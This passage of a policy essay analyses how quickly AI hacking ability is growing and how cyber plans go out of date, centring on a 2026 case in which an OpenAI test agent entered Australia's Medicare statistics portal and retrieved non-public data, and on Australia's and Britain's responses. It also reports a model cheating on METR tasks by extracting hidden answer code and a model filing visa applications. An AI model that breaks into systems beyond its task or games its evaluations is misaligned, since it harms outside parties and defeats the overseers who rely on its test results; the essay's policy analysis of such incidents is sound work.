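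With a doubling time of eight months, the hospital assumption fails after 16 months, in May 2028. With a doubling time of four months, it fails after eight months, in September 2027. A ministry that started revising its plan at once and took a year would finish four months before the assumption failed in the first case and four months after it failed in the second.

| Doubling time | Fails after, if *m* = 2 | If *m* = 4 | If *m* = 16 | If *m* = 64 | Growth over a 24-month plan |
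|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 48 months | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 18.8 months | 28.2 months | About 34-fold |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months | 64-fold |

A bigger safety margin adds less time than one might expect. If the ministry made hospitals twice as hard to break into, so that an attack took an expert eight hours, the assumption would hold for only one doubling time longer. A mistake about the doubling time, *d*, is more serious, because halving *d* halves the life of every assumption in the plan.

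The same arithmetic can be used to set the level for a signpost. If officials need *L* months of warning, the capability will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time, so they should start revising when it reaches *m* ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*) times its starting value. With a one-year lag and an eight-month doubling time, the ministry should act when models can complete tasks of about 1.4 hours. With a four-month doubling time, it should have acted at half an hour, which models passed before the plan came out.

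### British estimates of hacking ability

Britain's AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes for an 80 per cent success rate.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. An assessor who used the November estimate would have given the hospital assumption 16 months, and three months later would have had to cut that to about nine. A plan's estimate of the doubling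 time is therefore also an assumption, and it can go out of date sooner than the rest of the plan.

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But two models that AISI tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, reached a similar result with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. These figures also show faster growth in recent years, but they aren't directly comparable with AISI's because Lyptus reported horizons at a 50 per cent success rate.

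AISI can no longer measure the best models well. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its true horizon could be a little above 12 hours or far above. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do.

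### How the starting year changes the answer

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the longest record of time horizons, mostly for software tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the horizon at 50 per cent success, depending on how far back the trend begins. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for each doubling time.

| Trend begins | Doubling time | Assumption with *m* = 4 fails after | Growth over 24 months |
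|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | About 13 months | About 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 9 months | About 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 6 months | About 300-fold |

A minister who wanted to look prepared could cite the first row, and a campaigner who wanted to alarm people could cite the last, without either misquoting METR. The recent trend is more relevant to a two-year plan if whatever sped up progress in 2024 is still at work, but it is based on fewer models. AISI's analysis of METR's data from late 2024 onwards, at 80 per cent success, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

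The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

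By May 2026, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. A month later it ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating (METR, 2026). For instance, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would exaggerate its skill, but counting them as failures might understate it, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

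METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The first premise is therefore well supported for work that a computer can check, such as finding a flaw in software, but much less so for work such as choosing what to research.

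### The letter of 29 November 2026

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI could significantly speed up the development of its own successors as early as 2027, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. If that happens, capability will grow faster and *d* will shrink while a plan is in force.

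Some of their evidence came from developers. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, compared with about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

These numbers measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Agents that run six times as many experiments won't help much if researchers have time to study only a few more results. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found it unclear how much AI is accelerating research, because the leading developers don't report on it systematically. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that they didn't know when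 or by how much progress would accelerate, and added that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also cautioned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

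If growth in hacking ability sped up by the same factor of two, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.4, and the hospital assumption would last less than five months. If growth kept accelerating, the formula would give dates that are too late. For example, if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, six doublings would take about 19 months instead of 24.

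Officials may also learn about a new capability late. According to Inc. Russia's report on the letter, developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them. The directors also wrote that signs of AI improving itself may appear only after the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This delay adds to the revision lag, which starts only when evidence arrives. If officials learn about a capability three months after a developer has it, and *d* is four months, the capability will have grown by about another 70 per cent before they start work.

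### A test that failed on its first use

AISI published a newer result on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and two OpenAI models broke in the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). De Zoete said AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

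One test isn't enough to estimate a doubling time. This one was pass or fail, with the goal of taking over a single administrator account, so a modest gain in skill could take a model from always failing to always succeeding. But the result is good evidence that hacking ability didn't stall after the spring, when models reached the limits of AISI's earlier tests.

The test also made the attack easier than it would be in many real companies. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models better access than AISI intended. But AISI described the result as a lower bound, since larger budgets or better tools could improve it.

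Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that organisations' cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. An assessment finished at the end of December 2025 was 11 months old when the centre gave its warning. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, hacking ability had grown about fivefold in that time. If the centre is right, such an assessment could tolerate less growth than that. This rough inference suggests that an *m* of 4 is realistic.

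Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also advised organisations to find and deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days". The invented strategy's target for hospitals, seven days by December 2028, would already fall short of this advice two years before its deadline.

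### How long the European Union took

The EU's AI Act shows how long a revision can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its last major duties will apply more than seven years later.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | December 2023 | About 32 |
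| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

Not all of this is revision lag, because the EU had no earlier AI Act to revise in 2021. The rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, are a better example of it. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and had no specific rules for such models. Some member states had already raised this gap, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made it obvious. Counting from that release, the EU took about a year to agree on new rules, 32 months to bring them into effect and 44 months to make them enforceable.

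Models became much more capable during those months. METR's January 2026 estimates put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, roughly a 90-fold increase in 32 months. Given the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate alone, the increase could be anywhere from about 50-fold to about 210-fold. METR also later corrected an error that affected its measurements, but even a 50-fold increase is far more than a margin of 4.

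A defender of the EU could say that 44 months is too harsh a measure, because developers had legal duties after 32 months and could start preparing for them once there was a political agreement. Parts of the Act also need no revision when models improve. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks is as useful for a model that can hack for 100 hours as for one that can hack for an hour, so in effect its *m* has no limit. Fixed numbers, such as the compute threshold, go out of date much more easily.

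The EU can act faster, as it did when it postponed its high-risk rules. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), about eight months after the proposal and six days before the first deadline. Postponing duties is usually easier than agreeing on new ones, so eight months is probably close to the shortest lag to expect from an EU law.

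### Which premise each objection weakens

When models pass every task in a test, nobody can use it to measure a doubling time, which weakens the first premise. But this is no reason to think that growth has slowed. An assessor who wants a recent figure has to extend the trend from early 2026 or wait for harder tests, and should use a range of doubling times either way.

Many experts expect slower change, which is also relevant to the first premise. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century. The institute used a demanding definition, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast is compatible with a short doubling time for hacking ability, because models might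 be able to break into hospital networks decades before they can do every office job. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 or so points a year since September 2024, and has not kept speeding up. This counts against the claim that *d* is shrinking, but it is consistent with the first premise. If, say, every five points corresponded to a doubling of some capability, that capability would double about every 4.3 months for as long as the steady rise lasted.

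METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace seems to conflict with the steady index. The most likely explanation is that METR also saw models Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this properly while Anthropic withholds the evidence.

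A more basic objection to the second premise is that risk may not grow in proportion to task length. Suppose a plan can tolerate four times the risk, and the time horizon doubles every four months. If risk grows in proportion to the horizon, the plan lasts eight months. If risk grows only with the square root of the horizon, the plan can tolerate a 16-fold increase in task length and lasts 16 months. If risk grows with the square of the horizon, the plan lasts four months. Nobody has measured this relationship, and risk may jump rather than rise smoothly. For example, an attacker may get no patient records until the break-in is complete, and then get all of them.

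The second premise also treats *m* as fixed, but defenders can raise it. AISI points out that AI can help them find and repair weaknesses. If the expert time needed to break into hospitals' systems doubled every eight months while attackers' ability doubled every four, the assumption would last 16 months instead of eight.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that models completed at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast from METR's chart. This seriously challenges the first premise for plans about jobs or the pace of research, which depend on how well AI does real work. The challenge is weaker for hacking, which is more like the tests because a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked.

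The second premise is weaker for assumptions about what most organisations do, because they adopt AI slowly. Canada's target for business use of AI, a fivefold rise by 2034, implies a doubling about every three and a half years. A plan for retraining office workers could therefore stay valid through several generations of models. Criminals don't have to wait for most organisations to adopt AI, and they may already be adopting it faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims and investigators getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

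None of these objections shortens the revision lag. For a government to keep up, the doubling time must be at least *L* ÷ log₂(*m*). If *m* is 4 and a government takes a year, that is six months. The government would be in time at AISI's first estimate of eight months but late at 4.7 months, so whether it keeps up depends on the disputed measurements. With the same *m* and the EU's 44 months, the doubling time would have to be at least 22 months, more than twice as long as even Lyptus's estimate for the whole period since 2019.

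## Threat models that changed in 2026

Unless officials are watching the right threat, a doubling time can't show them when a plan will fail. They could update their estimate of criminals' hacking ability every month and still miss a break-in that no criminal planned. Such a break-in happened in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent on a research task entered a government portal for health statistics.

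A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and at what stage. It can go out of date when a known threat grows or a new kind appears.

### A wrong number or a missing category

When a threat grows, a number in the plan becomes wrong. Tony Burke, Australia's minister for home affairs and cyber security, said in November that the time between someone detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If those figures are right, a plan that gives agencies a month to repair weaknesses would need a much shorter deadline, but agencies would still be doing the same job against the same attackers.

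A new kind of threat leaves a plan missing a category. Suppose a plan puts the yearly chance of a serious break-in at a health agency at 10 per cent from criminals and 5 per cent from foreign spies. If AI doubles both risks, officials can change the figures to 20 and 10. But if an AI agent that a developer is testing could also break in, the plan in effect puts that chance at zero, and officials need to add a new estimate.

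Leaving out stray AI agents matters more for some parts of a plan than for others. Fixing a security flaw keeps out both criminals and stray agents, but the threat of prison, sanctions on a foreign government and intelligence about criminal gangs work only against people who intend to attack.

In mid-2026 Australian agencies mostly described a growing threat. In May the Australian Government advised departments in a policy advisory that frontier AI increases the risks from known vulnerabilities, old systems and weak security habits. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reads this as treating AI as an accelerant, "rather than a wholly new category of risk". On 11 June the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026) announced the next stage of the national cyber strategy and cited "rapid jumps in capability".

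On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). The text published by the directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. A few days before the warning, an agent that wasn't working for an adversary had entered a health portal.

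### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. That portal is run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

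Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
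| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cyber team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review | 97 |

The agent entered the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI sent its email 83 days later, on 9 September (both dates are in US time). The public found out in late September, more than three months after the intrusion.

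The government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to a public tip-off address that the cyber team checked once a day, and the news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. According to Head Topics, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government.

### Four assumptions that failed

Cyber plans usually assume that a person directs each attack. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks each organisation to make a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious actors using AI and from the organisation's own use of AI. The OpenAI agent fits neither category, because nobody told it to attack and Services Australia wasn't using it.

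The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication came closer. It examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact, including agents used by "unknown external parties", according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). But it starts from organisations adopting agents, whereas OpenAI was still testing this agent. By 12 August, when GovTech Review reported on the study, OpenAI had recorded the intrusion.

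Criminal law also tends to require a person who intended the act. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. When journalists asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

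Another common assumption is that danger begins when a company releases a model to the public. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describe the OpenAI model as "non-public", so a rule that applies only at launch would not have covered it. The Cabinet Office reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. That is good advice, but it wouldn't have covered this model either, because OpenAI hadn't released it.

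Governments have also assumed that developers can keep a model's mistakes during testing from affecting anyone outside the company. That is hard when the test needs the internet. Developers can't disconnect an agent that has to research medical spending online, so they have to control what it does there. The Medicare case was not the only one. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* refers to "a string of hacking incidents" involving models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

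The assumption that developers report incidents promptly failed in two ways. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion, which it found only through a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It then took at least 29 days after recording the incident to notify Services Australia. If a law had required notice within 24 hours of discovery, OpenAI's email to the agency would have arrived by about 13 August, still eight weeks after the intrusion. To give notice earlier than that, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely while they were working.

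Services Australia learned about the intrusion from OpenAI, so a duty on the victim would not have filled the gap. The agency already had a similar problem with stolen Medicare numbers. In its plans for such breaches, first made in 2022, it acknowledges that it cannot legally compel other organisations to share information about them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. ANAO, the national audit office, recommended better sharing of information about breaches at other organisations. That audit concerned personal identifiers, not AI agents, but in both cases the agency depends on others to tell it what happened.

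### Australia's review and proposed law

Albanese's department led a "rapid review" of the incident with Services Australia, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the government's cyber security bodies. Under its terms of reference, the review covered five subjects:

- reporting requirements
- how federal bodies share information and escalate incidents
- AI companies' obligations to notify and cooperate
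- whether existing laws deter AI-driven incidents
- how to strengthen government systems

None of the five mentions controls on models before release, so the review could have produced a faster email without making the intrusion less likely.

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but kept the report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendations most relevant to the failed assumptions.

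Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, where a model does something its developer didn't intend. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. Australia already has a scheme, known as limited use, that restricts how the government can use information that organisations volunteer about cyber incidents. Both recommendations drop the assumption that developers will report promptly without a rule or an incentive.

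Recommendation 8 is to consider changing criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that behaves harmfully and don't take reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer need to find someone who had ordered an attack, so the offence wouldn't rely on the assumption that a person directs each one.

The government can easily meet these recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no reporting rule or start date. The government could briefly consider a reporting duty, reject it, and still have carried out recommendation 3.

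Ministers made firmer commitments in a separate announcement that day. They plan to pass a law, the Australian AI Standards, for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties:

- maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
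- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as technology changes

The duty to maintain security controls is the most important addition because it replaces the assumptions that danger begins at public release and that test environments are contained. Unlike faster notification, it also addresses the cause of the Medicare incident. All six duties reflect recommendations that a parliamentary committee on AI sent to Albanese on 12 October.

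A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties". Ministers expect to announce more details by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027. Piper Alderman points out that ministers have left much undefined.

| Unsettled point | Why it would matter in a case like Medicare |
|---|---|
| Which companies count as frontier AI companies | The test could be computing power, capability or revenue, and a small developer's agent can also break into a portal |
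| What independent evaluation involves | An evaluation just before launch would come too late for a model still in training |
| What counts as a serious risk or an incident | OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed personal data, so a definition based on privacy might exclude the case |
| How soon "rapidly" is | A limit of 24 hours and one of 30 days would give very different results |
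| How large the penalties are, and whether directors are liable | A fine that seems large in Canberra may be small for OpenAI |
| Whether companies that report get legal protection | Without it, a company may hesitate to report its own mistake |
| When the duties begin | Until then, developers have no new obligations |

A useful test of the future bill is whether it would have applied to the June incident, which Albanese also didn't answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. A duty to notify within a week of discovery would clearly have applied to OpenAI. It is less certain that the "failure to prevent" offence would have, because a court would have to decide whether the intrusion, which Albanese called "minor", was harmful conduct and whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps.

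The law would also reach only some companies. A developer with no business in Australia could train an agent abroad and cause the same kind of incident. Information Age reports that the government wants companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give officials more "access and influence". But training there would put more of the risky testing in the country, and would help only with the developers that came.

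Australia's plan doesn't yet include the staff to carry it out. Officials said the Australian AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job. Australia could therefore repeat other institutes' staffing problems and have a legal right to evaluate models but too few people to use it.

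### Britain's measures of 12 October

Britain announced its measures four weeks before Australia, as part of the package from the Cabinet Office. Several deal with incidents that nobody intended.

The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. They no longer assume that a person directs each attack, and this could change what officials do in the first hour. Officials might respond to a criminal gang by trying to identify its members and cut off their money, but the quickest way to stop an agent that nobody is directing may be to ask its developer to end the run, if officials know whose agent it is.

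The government will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules, to protect hospitals and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. These changes would extend rules designed mainly for attacks by people to cover loss of control, but stronger duties on hospitals wouldn't stop AI developers from running careless tests.

A third measure would require reports of near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm, such as the OpenAI agent's failed attempt to enter the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's systems. If the measure covered developers, officials could learn that a developer's agents were trying to enter private systems before one succeeded, and the government would no longer have to assume that developers report promptly. But the government hasn't settled who would have to report near misses. The Bill's reporting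 duties fall on essential services, which may not notice them.

Britain also plans to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they develop and test their systems. This could provide independent evidence of whether test environments are contained, instead of leaving it to assumption, but the government has promised details only "in the coming months".

| Assumption | Australia's replacement | Britain's replacement |
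|---|---|---|
| A person directs each attack | Options for a "failure to prevent" offence | Planning for incidents involving agents; loss of control in the Bill and wider rules |
| Danger begins at public release | Security controls at every stage; independent evaluation, if it covers unreleased models | No specific measure |
| Test environments are contained | Security controls at every stage | Support for AI verification |
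| Developers report incidents promptly | Compulsory notification and possible legal protection | Possible reporting of near misses |

Australia has gone further than Britain because it has said what it will require of developers, though in loose terms. In October, Britain promised mostly to "explore" and "look at" subjects, with no dates. Its clearest gap was in the period before a model's release, and the following month MPs listed weak controls on training, testing and containment among ten gaps. Britain's work on responding to agents is still useful, because Australia's six duties apply to companies and don't tell officials what to do during an incident.

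### Planning for the last incident

These measures could be an overreaction. The Medicare intrusion did little damage, and OpenAI could have prevented it by supervising one kind of test better. People attack Australian systems far more often. ABC Color's *Australia alerta de una amenaza cibernética sin precedentes* (2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre responded to more than 1,500 incidents in 2025–26, over 20 per cent more than a year earlier, and issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity, up almost 80 per cent.

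The Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report, published on 27 October, deals largely with criminals and hackers working for states. It also says that threats have emerged "from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing". But a government that rebuilt its defences around stray test agents would be preparing for a smaller danger than the one from criminals and state hackers.

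On present evidence, human misuse is a larger danger than stray AI agents. But the statistics may exaggerate the difference, because they include only incidents that somebody notices, and a stray agent has no reason to contact the victim the way a criminal who wants a ransom does. Services Australia didn't know about the OpenAI agent for 12 weeks, and might never have known if OpenAI hadn't written to it.

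Faulty tests can be rare and still cause regular incidents. If developers carry out five billion agent runs a year and one in a billion ends in a break-in, there will be five break-ins a year. If they run ten times as many agents, they have to make failures ten times rarer to keep the number at five. More capable agents could also do more damage in each break-in.

Many of the responses protect against both stray AI agents and criminals who use AI. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, Australia's home affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. Criminals could exploit the same weaknesses. Two British pilots that used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems also protect against both dangers. Controls on testing target developers' own failures more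 narrowly, but developers would bear most of the cost. Work on the two dangers competes mainly for expert staff, since an evaluator who investigates a stray agent can't spend that week testing what criminals could do with a new model.

Albanese committed to national AI standards in July, two months before OpenAI told the government about the intrusion, so Australia's law didn't begin with the incident either. The incident has probably made reporting a larger part of the standards.

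The greater risk is that the law will fit the last incident too closely. If it defines an incident as an AI agent breaking into a computer system, it could miss a case like the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications on a real website, apparently without breaking into anything. Recommendation 3 avoids this because the reports it proposes would cover events "including but not limited to" misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The bill could do the same by requiring a report whenever a model acts outside its authorised task and affects someone outside the company.

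## Revising a plan without losing the means to judge it

Australia plans to make frontier AI companies follow safety standards that officials will update as the technology changes. Officials who can update a standard at any time can also loosen it just before a company misses it, and a government can do the same with its own targets.

In the invented hospital plan, the target was to repair critical software flaws in seven days on average by December 2028. If hospitals still take 12 days in November 2028 and ministers change the target to 14, the plan will officially have succeeded. But keeping the seven-day target could also be a mistake, because hospitals could meet it and still be slower than Britain's cyber agency advises. Outsiders need a fixed target to show that the plan has failed, while hospitals need one that gets stricter as attackers get faster.

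### What to fix and what to change

A government can hold constant the parts of a plan that outsiders use to judge it, and let officials change the parts that depend on the technology.

| Fixed for the life of the plan | Open to change |
|---|---|
| The outcome, such as fewer days of hospital care lost to cyberattacks | Thresholds, such as the seven-day repair target |
| The body responsible for the outcome | The list of risks |
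| The duty to report results, with dates | Test methods |

Whenever officials change something, they publish the new version beside the old one, with the reason and the evidence. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, does something similar for its Thames plan. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the agency corrected its projected loss of intertidal habitat, such as mudflats and marshes, from 1,200 hectares by 2105 to 598. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing about the correction might credit the plan with saving 602 hectares.

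The weak point of this arrangement is that changing a threshold can change the result. Suppose an institute has to check every model above a capability threshold, and it checks 15 out of 20. If officials raise the threshold so that the five unchecked models no longer count, the score rises from 75 to 100 per cent without extra testing. To expose this, the government could report the score under both thresholds for a year. It could also apply looser targets only to future years. Ministers in the hospital example could then set a 14-day target for 2029, but they would still have missed the seven-day target for 2028.

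The fixed outcome has to describe the harm, not who causes it. If a plan had promised "fewer break-ins by criminals and foreign spies", the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal would not have counted.

### Four ways to build in revision

Governments have several ways to change a plan. In a scheduled review, officials re-examine it on a set date. An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. A trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that sets off a particular action. With delegated power, a legislature lets a minister or regulator update the details of a law without the need for a new one. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

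| Device | Speed | Cost | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | With yearly reviews, a problem waits six months on average before anyone looks at it | Low and predictable | Officials hold the review and change nothing |
| Expiry date | No faster than the date allows | High, since legislators must vote again even on rules that work | Opponents end a good rule by delaying the vote |
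| Trigger | Fast, because the decision is already made | High, since somebody has to design it and keep monitoring | Companies or officials avoid finding out that the event has happened |
| Delegated power | Weeks or months, if the official chooses to act | Moderate, mostly for expert staff | A minister loosens a rule for a favoured company without a vote |

Delegating the power to change a rule speeds up the decision but doesn't force anyone to make it. The European Commission has this power over the AI Act's compute threshold, but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to using it. An expiry date forces a decision, but a useful rule can lapse by accident. For example, the American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in December 2026, whether or not it was working.

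Triggers are the hardest to set. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that responds too late lets harm build up unnoticed. Companies also tend to resist precise triggers because they reduce managers' freedom to decide.

A government can combine the devices so that each makes up for another's weakness. For example, when an openly released model passes the institute's hardest hospital test, a regulator might have 30 days to publish a shorter repair deadline. The new deadline would take effect at once but lapse after a year unless parliament approved it, and an outsider could check each of these dates.

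### Adaptive pathways in the Rhine delta

Water planners have faced a similar problem, because a dike can last for decades and nobody knows exactly how high the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for making plans that change over time. The method builds on assumption-based planning, including its signposts and hedges, and adds a map of which actions could follow which.

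Planners first define success with indicators and targets. They then estimate when each possible action would stop meeting those targets, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its "sell-by date". This date is usually a range because it varies with the scenario. The map resembles a metro map, where each action is a line that ends at its sell-by date, with stations where planners can change to another line. Finally, planners choose trigger values at which they will change. A trigger has to come well before the sell-by date if the next action takes years to build.

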